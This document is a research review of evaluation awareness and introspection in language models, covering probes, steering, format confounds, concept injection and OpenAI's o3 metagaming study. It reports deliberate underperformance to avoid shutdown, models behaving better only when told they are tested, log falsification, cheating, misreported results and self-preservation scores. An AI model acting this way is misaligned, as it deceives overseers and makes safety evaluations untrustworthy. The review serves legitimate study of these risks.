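Nguyen and colleagues then scored prompts from four safety tests for deception. The probe classified 100% of the prompts in an insider-trading scenario as test-like, 94% in a test of deliberate underperformance, 81% in a role-playing test and 37% in a set of short scenarios that reward lying. They conclude that models may recognise many such tests as artificial. But the probe also mistakenly gave test-like scores to real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems, which suggests that it responds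 to something simpler.

To see whether the direction affects behaviour, the researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Llama normally answered 58.6% correctly. With a system prompt that told it that it was being evaluated, would be shut down if it seemed too competent, and should answer badly, accuracy fell to 15.6%. They measured how much of this gap an intervention closed:

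recovery = (accuracy after intervention − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6).

Steering along the probe direction recovered less than 5%. Steering with individual features from a learned dictionary recovered up to 25%, for an accuracy of about 26%. A feature for Japanese emoticons, an unrelated control, recovered nearly 22%, so the effect was hardly specific to evaluation. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling the model that it was deployed and not in an evaluation recovered 83%.

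Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Llama doesn't use this representation when it underperforms on purpose. It had little need to in the experiment, because the system prompt told it to answer badly and it could comply without working out for itself whether the situation was a test.

### Tests look different from chats

Benchmark questions tend to have lettered options, fixed templates and complete sentences, while real users tend to write short, untidy requests. So a probe that only detects the layout of a benchmark will separate benchmark questions from user requests almost perfectly.

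In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated format from context with a 2×2 design. Two of the four prompt sets are the usual ones: questions from three benchmarks, and the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations. For the third, a language model rewrote users' requests as benchmark questions. The fourth uses opening lines from a dialogue-reasoning benchmark as a stand-in for tests in conversational form.

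The table gives the share of prompts that each predictor classifies as evaluation. The first two rows are hypothetical, and the last two are Devbunova's results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 24.

| Predictor | Test, benchmark format | Real use, casual format | Test, casual format | Real use, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector of context | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Pure detector of format | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
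| Probe with standard training | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Probe with paired training | 98.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 7.2% |

The usual test covers only the first two columns of figures, where a format detector does as well as a context detector. The two detectors differ in the other two columns, where the standard probe behaved almost exactly like a format detector. This held at every layer in the study, from 8 to 31. Length can't explain the result, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training sets. Formal language can't explain it either, because the probe still classified nearly all users' requests as real use after they were rewritten in an academic tone with the same layout.

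For the paired training, Devbunova trained a new probe on all four sets so that format no longer predicted the label. The false alarm rate on reformatted requests fell from 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova takes this to mean that the probe can learn context when format doesn't predict the label.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. The probe's training and test prompts came from the same four sets, and both "real use" sets contain the same users' requests in different layouts, so the probe could have learned to recognise the kinds of things ChatGPT users ask about. An opening line of dialogue also gives little sign that it comes from a benchmark, so a probe that classifies 100% of such lines as tests has probably learned what that benchmark's lines look like. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the sets are only proxies. A fairer check would test the paired probe on sources not used in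 its training. Both probes classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks as real use, although these prompts look like ordinary harmful requests.

This objection applies less to Nguyen and colleagues' direction, because its training pairs have the same layout. The format could still affect the direction's score on SAD if the direction overlaps with one that represents exam-like text.

### Detection across 37 models

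Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, applied several of these tests to 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, counting some models' reasoning and non-reasoning modes separately. They first tested behaviour by asking each model whether chat transcripts came from an evaluation.

On this task, 24 of the 37 models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators and 0.789 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in earlier work. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer were close to chance.

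The researchers then used Devbunova's four sets, where a pure detector of format would score roughly 0.5:

| Model | Chat transcripts | Format controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 0.676 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-reasoning | 0.675 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3-4B, non-reasoning | 0.667 | 0.541 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.644 | 0.491 |

These models lost most or all of their advantage over chance. Gemma3-1B-Instruct, one of the small models that could barely classify the transcripts, had the best score on the controlled sets, 0.622. Phi-4-mini-instruct scored 0.329, well below chance, so its errors were consistent. These two results suggest that other quirks of the four sets affect the answers, so 0.622 probably overstates how well any of these models recognises a test regardless of its format.

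### Probes that survive a rewrite

Nayan and colleagues also report a case where the hidden states seem to hold more than the model's answers reveal. They added text to SAD prompts and asked Gemma2-9B-Instruct to classify them, while a logistic-regression probe, trained only on the original prompts, read the hidden states:

| Text added to every prompt | Accuracy of the model's answers | AUROC of the probe |
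|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 0.996 |
| Instructions to reason and reply in a fixed format | 51.0% | 0.983 |
| A statement that the assistant is undergoing testing | 42.7% | 0.991 |
| The same, with a warning that training may change its values | 33.8% | 0.991 |

They conclude that the rewrites damage the model's answer but leave its internal distinction between test and deployment prompts intact. The added text explains much of this. It was the same for both kinds of prompt, so the probe could still use whatever distinguished the originals, including their format. The statement about testing also pushed the model toward calling every prompt a test, which is not unreasonable given that statement. Its accuracy rose by 27.5 percentage points on test prompts and fell by 57 points on deployment prompts.

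The result also comes from a single model and one kind of probe, logistic regression, which can use any direction that separates two sets of prompts. A difference-of-means probe stayed near chance in the same test. The high scores therefore show that the two halves of SAD are easy to tell apart in the hidden states, but not that the model represents being tested independently of the prompt's format.

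For more relevant evidence, the researchers trained directions on matched pairs in ten Gemma models and tested the directions on Devbunova's four sets. The AUROC at each model's best layer was between 0.631 and 0.752, so some signal remains when format is controlled, but the average over all layers was only 0.459 to 0.601. Choosing the best of several dozen layers after seeing the results can raise the score considerably, even if the direction tracks nothing in particular.

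### Steering at one layer and at several

When Nayan and colleagues steered three models at a single layer, the AUROC of the models' verdicts on the chat transcripts changed by at most 0.017. They had much larger effects when they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layers 4, 9 and 15 together:

| Intervention | Tests judged to be tests | Real chats judged to be tests | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 67.1% | 0.676 |
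| Push towards evaluation | 85.2% | 82.8% | 0.552 |
| Random push, same strength | 71.0% | 57.5% | 0.685 |
| Push towards deployment | 51.8% | 46.3% | 0.601 |
| Random push, opposite sign | 84.9% | 78.6% | 0.608 |

The push towards evaluation made the model label more prompts as tests, and the push towards deployment made it label fewer. The random pushes did not shift its answers in the expected way. This is good evidence that the direction can control what the model says about its situation. The drop in AUROC is weaker evidence, because one of the random pushes lowered it almost as much as the push towards deployment.

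The comparison doesn't show that several layers are necessary, since the single-layer experiments used different models. The multi-layer intervention may have been stronger overall. It lowered accuracy on grade-school maths by two to three percentage points.

In the same intervention, a push towards evaluation raised the share of harmful requests that Llama complied with by 7.5 percentage points, and a push towards deployment lowered it by about as much. This is the reverse of the usual worry that models behave better when they think someone is testing them.

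### One capability or several

Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across their models and found a significant rank correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. If evaluation awareness were a single trait, a model that ranked high on one measure should tend to rank high on the others. In the one significant pair, models that were better at recognising evaluation transcripts changed their responses to harmful requests less when the framing changed, for example when the prompt called the situation hypothetical (ρ = −0.79). Model size did not explain this link.

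How well a model recognised transcripts was unrelated to its performance on the format-controlled sets (ρ = −0.18) and to its best probe score (ρ = −0.11). The researchers therefore conclude that evaluation awareness is at least three loosely connected things: a distinction in the hidden states, an ability to recognise tests that relies largely on format, and how much rewording affects that ability.

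The missing correlations may be due to noise, because noisy measures correlate poorly even when they measure the same trait. Many models scored near 0.5 on the controlled sets, which leaves little real variation to correlate with anything, and the best probe score depends partly on which layer scored highest by chance. With 32 to 36 models, a correlation also has to reach about 0.35 to be significant. The results show that one of these scores can't be substituted for another, but they are weaker evidence that the underlying abilities are distinct.

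### Scale or training

Researchers disagree about what makes a model distinguish tests from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied Nguyen and colleagues' yes-or-no pairs to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They report that the signal distinguishing the two grows with model size as a power law, and suggest using this relationship to forecast the behaviour of larger models.

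Some of their choices make the trend look more regular than it may be. They measured how far the AUROC was from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that scored 0.3, and therefore rated real use as more test-like than tests, counted as much as one that scored 0.7. They kept only the best layer of each model, and larger models usually have more layers to choose from. They also left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because the signal in those models did not increase with size. One 20-billion-parameter model scored much higher with its default chat template than with two others.

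Nayan and colleagues found that model size had only a weak effect on the ability to recognise transcripts, with AUROC rising by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Reasoning modes did not reliably improve it. They conclude that training matters more than scale.

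However, one study read hidden states, while the other asked models for a verdict, and a base model may do badly on the second task because it is poor at answering questions in general. Nayan and colleagues' probe results on SAD fit neither explanation. The highest score, 0.860, came from Llama3.2-1B-Instruct, one of the smallest models, and in 7 of 11 comparisons the base model's best probe beat that of its instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning may therefore help a model express the distinction more than it helps create it.

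*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared training checkpoints of Olmo 3. At each stage, the study built a direction from 16 "real user" and "AI evaluator" pairs and used it to separate questions in an honesty benchmark from real chats. The base models already separated the two. Supervised fine-tuning improved the separation, and later stages changed it little. The directions from the three post-trained stages were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

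A base model's ability to do this is unsurprising, because its training text contains both exams and conversations, and distinguishing them helps it predict the next word. It can do so without representing that it is itself being tested. The evaluation prompts and chats in this study also differ in topic, style and length, so the improvement after fine-tuning could partly reflect greater sensitivity to those differences.

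This evidence suggests that the distinction begins in pretraining and that fine-tuning strengthens it in at least one model family. No one has yet proven that the distinction grows predictably with model size.

### What models write and what probes detect

Verbalised awareness has a different history in the same models. Heidari and colleagues had another language model check 3,000 stretches of reasoning or text per checkpoint for any sign that the model thought someone was testing or watching it:

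| Checkpoint | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| After preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

In the larger model, the rate rose again at the last stage, although the probe direction hardly changed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on two sets of harmful requests, with similar rates after the first two stages of post-training and a much higher rate after reinforcement learning. That last stage may have taught the model to write more about its situation without making its internal distinction any clearer.

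Such figures depend heavily on the judge's instructions. A second judge with looser instructions found signs of awareness in 57 to 67% of the same post-trained Olmo outputs. Heidari and colleagues read a sample of the outputs on which the judges disagreed, and most contained reasoning about an assigned role, with no mention of a test.

They also checked whether models mentioned a test more often on prompts that produced more test-like hidden states. In six models, the rank correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of them a random direction did at least as well. Models rarely mentioned a test, which makes a strong correlation hard to find, but a useful detector should still beat a random direction.

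Steering along the same direction did change what the models wrote. On the judge's scale from 0 to 3, the average score rose by up to 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. But the direction comes from pairs that differ in words such as "evaluator", so steering strongly along it could make a model write about tests just by promoting that topic, without changing the model's estimate of whether it is being tested.

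Feng and colleagues intervened on individual neurons in the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They ranked the neurons by the difference between their activity in sentences that mentioned a test and their activity in the rest of the same reasoning. They then held the top 5,000 at their average for ordinary sentences while the model wrote. Across their models and benchmarks, the share of answers that verbalised awareness of being tested fell from between 12.6% and 51.8% to 1.4% or less. Holding the same number of random neurons had little effect.

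The intervention also lowered the score of a separate difference-of-means probe when the text stayed the same, so it changed more than the wording. Intervening on 30,000 neurons lowered the score by 1.98 even on prompts where the model had not begun to reason. But intervening on random neurons lowered it by 1.07, so over half of that drop wasn't specific to evaluation awareness.

Their most important result is that QwQ-32B refused fewer harmful requests after the intervention, even in answers that would never have mentioned a test. The loss of sentences about testing accounted for only 4 to 10% of the decrease. Some of the neurons promote words such as "test", and others promote "refuse" and "avoid". When the researchers held the neurons fixed but preserved their combined output along a known direction for refusal, about half of the lost refusals returned, and the model still rarely mentioned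 testing.

A direction or set of neurons that changes both evaluation awareness and safety may therefore act on safety directly. This complicates every steering result of this type, including Nayan and colleagues' effect on harmful requests. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, steering a 49-billion-parameter model towards evaluation lowered its self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%, while steering it the other way changed almost nothing. The steering may have lowered the score by making the model treat the situation as an evaluation, or by making it more cautious in general.

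### A belief or a cluster of cues

A model would believe it is being tested only if it combined different kinds of evidence into one judgement about its current situation. That judgement should stay the same when the test's format changes or its subject switches from maths to honesty, and it should update when the model is told whether it is really being tested. A model could instead respond to separate cues, such as lettered options, invented names and the word "benchmark", which each push its hidden state in a similar direction without being combined into one judgement.

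Heidari and colleagues' results for Nemotron-49B are hard to reconcile with the idea that the probe detects a belief about being tested. They averaged the probe score over all the tokens of a prompt and set the threshold using maths and trivia benchmarks. On the honesty benchmark, probe scores from the middle layers still separated tests from chats, but with the sign reversed, so tests scored like real use. A single representation of "this is a test" shouldn't change sign from one benchmark to another.

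The cues seem to become more varied as models grow. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. In models under 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons referred to formatting or artificial-looking details. Near 12 billion, that share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons referred to the prompt's purpose or a benchmark the model remembered. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but a second method gave a compatible result. In the smaller of two Phi-3 models, 5% of the tokens accounted for about 70% of the classification, compared with 45% in the larger one.

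Probes for evaluation awareness are difficult to validate because researchers don't know whether the model took a given prompt for a test. The prompt's source is a poor label, since a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, created a label by training Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention evaluations in its reasoning.

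The symbol responded strongly to what the prompt said about the situation, as these rates show:

| Prompts | No statement | "This is an evaluation" | "This is not an evaluation" | Steered towards evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 90.6% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
| WildChat (real chats) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 37.5% | 0.9% |

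(The statements are paraphrased.) When a sentence said that an exam question was not part of an evaluation, the model almost never produced the symbol, even though the question kept its format. The model can therefore disregard format when it has better evidence, which a pure format detector could not do. Without such a statement, the model relied on how the prompt looked. It nearly always marked exam questions and rarely marked harmful requests, though both came from tests. The symbol was more common on prompts where the original model would have said that the question looked like a test item, and slightly less common where it would have questioned the user's motives.

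Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from hidden states before it appeared. At the best position, just before the reasoning began, the four directions from matched pairs had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 over four sets of prompts. The best of the ten probes, which was trained on reasoning that mentioned tests, scored 0.661, and two newer ways of translating hidden states into words scored 0.717 and 0.632. One direction scored 0.931 on a set of reasoning puzzles, but the prompts in that set began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

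The two steering columns show that the direction that predicted the symbol poorly elsewhere could still switch it on and off. It can influence the model's verdict without containing that verdict. The failed predictions call for some caution because the researchers built their probes on the original model, and the extra training may have moved the information. The symbol is also a trained habit, so it can't show what an ordinary model represents spontaneously.

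These experiments support the view that models represent a cluster of cues typical of tests more than the view that they hold a belief about being tested. Models also have a concept of testing, and a statement in the prompt or steering the hidden states can make this concept affect their answers. On ordinary prompts, though, the standard probes mostly detect resemblance to past tests, and no probe here has reliably isolated a judgement that the present conversation is a test.

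*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares evaluations with records of the institute's own everyday use of a coding agent, and separates evaluation cues in the task from those in the environment around it. If a task looks like a test even when a real user sets it, a model will react the same way in both settings, so the test still predicts real behaviour. Cues that appear only in the test environment, such as an obviously fake company or an empty file system, undermine the test.

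## From internal tracking to situational awareness

Recognising a test is one part of situational awareness, which also covers what a model knows about itself. *Taken out of Context* (Berglund et al., 2023) calls a model situationally aware if it is aware that it is a model and can recognise whether it is being tested or deployed. *Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine et al., 2024), which introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), uses the term more broadly for a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances.

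SAD has more than 13,000 questions. Some ask a model to recognise its own text, predict its own behaviour or distinguish a test from real use. Others give instructions that a model can follow only by using certain facts about itself. Claude 3 Opus scored highest of the 16 models that Laine and colleagues tested, but it was far below the human baseline on some tasks. These scores are a poor guide to current models.

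Some of a model's situational awareness doesn't depend on tracking its output. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as one that answers in German. The models could then play such a chatbot without having seen an example of its replies, but only if the training data included many rewordings of the description. This knowledge is stored in the weights and is the same in every conversation. Tracking its own output could give a model additional information about the response in progress.

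### Four steps from a quantity to awareness

Suppose a prompt sets a limit of 20 tokens and the model has written 16. Four things would have to be true before it made sense to call the model aware of its position:

- The remaining budget is represented, so the hidden state carries the information that four tokens are left.
- It is available to other computations. The model can use it both to choose a shorter ending and to answer a question about the limit.
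- It is connected to a model of itself and its circumstances. The network represents that its own answer is about to be cut off, and not just that some text is near a boundary.
- The model acts on it, for example by finishing the sentence early.

Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the length of a line and uses it to predict a newline, but nothing in that mechanism requires the model to represent itself. A thermostat also registers a temperature and acts on it without representing itself.

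The table places the quantities from the earlier sections on these steps:

| Quantity | Represented | Available | Connected to self or circumstances | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Yes | Yes, for line breaks and sentence endings | No evidence; the count ignores who wrote the text | Yes, in predicting newlines |
| Remaining length | A forecast is decodable | Not shown | Little sign; models estimate their own answer lengths badly | Shown only where the prompt sets the length |
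| Confidence | Yes, though much of it is question difficulty | Yes, for ratings | Partly; ratings depend on an internal state | Yes, in abstaining |
| Authorship | Yes, as fit with the model's own predictions | Yes; surprise changes later predictions | Partly, in verdicts on prefills | Sometimes, in resisting inserted opinions |
| Evaluation | As cues typical of tests | Yes, after steering or a statement in the prompt | Not isolated | In some models |

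The evidence is weakest in the fourth column. Introspection experiments bear on it most directly because they test whether a model's statements about itself depend on its internal states.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

People have what philosophers call privileged access to some of their own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person feels directly but others must infer from the person's face or words. The equivalent test for a language model is whether it can report something about itself more accurately than an outside observer with the same evidence.

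Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained a model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model to make the same predictions about the first, using records of the first model's behaviour. The first model was more accurate, and it still predicted itself well after further training had changed its behaviour. But the method worked only on simple tasks.

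The first model may have succeeded by simulation, in effect starting to answer the hypothetical prompt and then reporting a feature of the result. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that this would be privileged access, since no other model can run the same computation. But simulation wouldn't require the model to represent anything about its own states.

In other tests, the outside observer does equally well. An earlier study found that a model could identify its own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens, from a sentence it had just written. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a different model could infer the temperature just as accurately from the same prompt and sentence. Song and colleagues (2025) compared models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models gave those sentences.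 A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed.

The result was similar for predicting whether a model's answer will be correct. Ashuach and colleagues found that using the model's own hidden states gave only a small advantage, and only on factual questions. No comparable study covers the model's position in its output or the length remaining.

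### Injecting a concept

Lindsey changed a Claude model's internal state directly and observed whether the model's report changed. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average hidden state for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the vector to its hidden states, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

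In tests with 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 both reported an injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. In successful trials, the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own earlier text.

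Lindsey checked several other explanations. The same vectors did not make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. The detection rate was still 18% when the prompt let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so the model wasn't claiming an injection just to be able to mention the injected concept. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9% of them.

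The ability depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised an injected concept.

Lindsey also tested whether the model would accept a word it hadn't chosen as its own. He asked it to read a sentence and reply with the first word that came to mind, then replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected the "bread" vector before the reply, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect.

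The model's verdict therefore depends on its state before the word appeared. Injecting a vector is a narrower change than G. and Lindsey's patch, which replaced everything the model had stored about the question. But the vector might have made bread seem relevant to the sentence, and so a reasonable reply, even if the model recalled no intention to say it. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, which rules out only the cruder version of this explanation.

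### Detection without identification

Other researchers have repeated the injection test on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts on two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the smaller Gemma3-27B and traced the mechanism.

| Study | Model | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
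|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | – | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B, base model | About 40% | – | 42.3% |

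The rates for Qwen and Llama come from each model's best layer and leave out incoherent answers, so they are not directly comparable with Lindsey's. The small number of control trials also leaves some uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. A model with a true rate of 10% would have about a 4% chance of producing no false alarms in 30 trials.

Qwen and Llama detected injections much more often than they correctly named the injected concept. When Qwen named a wrong concept, the answer was "apple" 75% of the time. Its other wrong answers also tended to be concrete, pleasant things, regardless of the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is. In one experiment, they placed the injected word in the model's earlier reply as a hint. The hint improved naming more than detection, which suggests that the two rely on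 different processes.

Their controls weaken the result for detection as well. With a strong injection at the layer where Qwen detected injections best, the model also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Qwen reported its own injections more often than it made any of these false claims, but only at some layers.

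Macar and colleagues found a two-stage mechanism in Gemma. Certain features after the injection layer respond to a disturbance and suppress "gate" features that otherwise make the model answer "no". The mechanism is more than a single direction for saying "yes". For some pairs of concepts, the model reported an injection whether the researchers added the difference between the two vectors or its opposite, and a single direction could respond to only one of those.

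The base model reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were. In OLMo-3.1-32B, accurate detection of injections first appeared after preference training, whereas in a closely related model the lower entropy on its own text appeared earlier, after supervised fine-tuning. This fits the earlier evidence that implicit recognition of a model's own text and explicit reports about it can rely on different mechanisms.

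A model can also deny something that it tracks internally. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied that anyone had injected a concept into its earlier context, but its middle layers contained a clear signal of the injection, which faded in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how models introspect, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

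The same study tested how well the model could recover which of nine concepts had been injected. The longer prompt raised the information about the concept from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits if all nine were equally likely. The model therefore has some information about the content, but Lederman and Mahowald object that this type of experiment doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from being more likely to name it after the injection.

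### An anomaly or a state of one's own

In these experiments, "my activations were altered" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding prompts such as "You are obsessed with X", which push the model towards a concept through the text alone.

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also reported injected thoughts after these prompts. That answer is understandable if the only alternative is to report nothing, so the researchers added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama chose among the three at close to chance, with a preference for reporting an injection, and Qwen mostly reported no intervention.

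The researchers conclude that the models may be detecting irregularity in general, but they don't claim that the models are incapable of introspection. In their view, introspection in the strong sense requires a second-order representation, one that represents something about another internal state. Accurate reports alone can't establish that a model has one. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state was unusually large would also detect injections, without having such a representation.

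They also re-examined experiments in which models learn, from examples in the prompt, to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. Classifiers given only the input words did as well as the models. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

*Introspection or entropy?* also argues that current open models don't introspect in this test, and checks whether an injection shifts answers to unrelated factual questions in the same way. Shiller (2026) repeated a year's worth of these experiments on many models in *LLM Introspection* and called the results "fairly messy". He thinks other factors explain much of the apparent introspection in open models, and that companies with stronger closed models must now show that theirs are different.

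Training can teach a model to detect injections accurately without improving related abilities much. A 7-billion-parameter model in *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) detected only 1.2% of injections before fine-tuning but detected them reliably afterward. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small model to detect injections with 100% accuracy and name the concept with 84% accuracy. Training on detection alone transferred little to naming concepts, and neither kind of training did much to help the model control its own representations.

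Injection experiments show that an internal state can affect a report without any change to the text, which is a stronger result than most probing studies provide. But the injected states are artificial, and a model that detects an injected vector for "bread" may still be unable to report a quantity that it computes during normal writing. Among the quantities in this report, the evidence that models can report such a quantity is strongest for confidence, because Kumaran and colleagues changed confidence ratings by swapping hidden states that the model had produced itself.

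### Reasoning about graders during training

It is easier to study whether models act on what they infer about their circumstances when the models reason in writing. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a joint study by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) analysed the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model during its training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. In one test where the instructions prohibited using code, the model considered whether anyone could inspect its tool calls.

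The study covers a period of reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training. During this period, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model's rate of making this claim on capability tests stayed at zero, so it had not simply started to call everything an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

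In one test, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase was not just a result of the model writing more. Reasoning about the evaluation also increased over training when, according to the prompt, a high score would block the model's deployment, but not when a low score would.

This reasoning was often confused. The model used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya found it hard to tell which one the model thought it was in. Metagaming can also be incorrect, as when a model recognises an alignment test but wrongly concludes that following harmful instructions will be rewarded. Metagaming therefore shows that a model takes its circumstances into account, but not that it has identified them correctly.

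The effects on behaviour varied. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the end of this training stage with the released model:

| Test | Metagaming, before → after | Misaligned actions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Underperforming to avoid a consequence | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

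In the log test, the model may have learned to behave well for better reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. The text alone is not enough to tell which. In real use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03% of assistant turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic. The model did not show that it knew it was in deployment in any of these cases.

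### One added line about a benchmark

A small experiment from November 2026 measured how a model's behaviour changed when it was told more about its situation. The experiment, described in the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), used a task designed to tempt agents into cheating. One version of the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

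| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line reduced cheating by 27 percentage points in the newer model and by 4 in the older one. The author thinks Fable 5.2 may be the first model whose cheating depends on whether the prompt says it is being tested.

The author also calls the work "very tentative", since it took only a couple of days. Because such runs are expensive, the author tested only one change to the prompt, chosen as the most telling one from an earlier post. The author changed the post's original title, "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid", after a reader's comment raised doubts.

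Other results in the post suggest that the model had not become honest in general. On most tasks in the author's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated. But in some runs that looked honest at first, it had misreported the numbers in its code. It also exploited flaws in a programming benchmark that was not designed as a trap. The author's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

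The experiment is evidence for the last of the four steps, acting on information about one's circumstances. It doesn't show that Fable 5.2 can detect a test unaided, because the line it was given contained that information. The line may also have worked as an instruction, since a model can take "measures agent behaviour" as a hint to behave well. A useful control would use a line stating that the environment is in real use and that staff review what agents do. If cheating fell just as much, the model would be responding to oversight in general rather than to being in a test.

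In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model, linked a choice the model made to its awareness of being tested. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not report how those choices changed.

### A building block or a residue

Self-tracking may contribute to situational awareness. A model needs some internal information about its answer to detect that the answer is about to be cut off, or that someone else wrote its opening sentence. Researchers have found this kind of information in models, and post-training makes it more useful to them.

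Alternatively, much of what probes find may be a statistical by-product, as in the by-product account of remaining length. An outside observer could often recover the same information from the text alone, and the model might never access it. This account is supported by evidence that text classifiers and other models' hidden states can also predict correctness, and that probes for evaluation respond to format.

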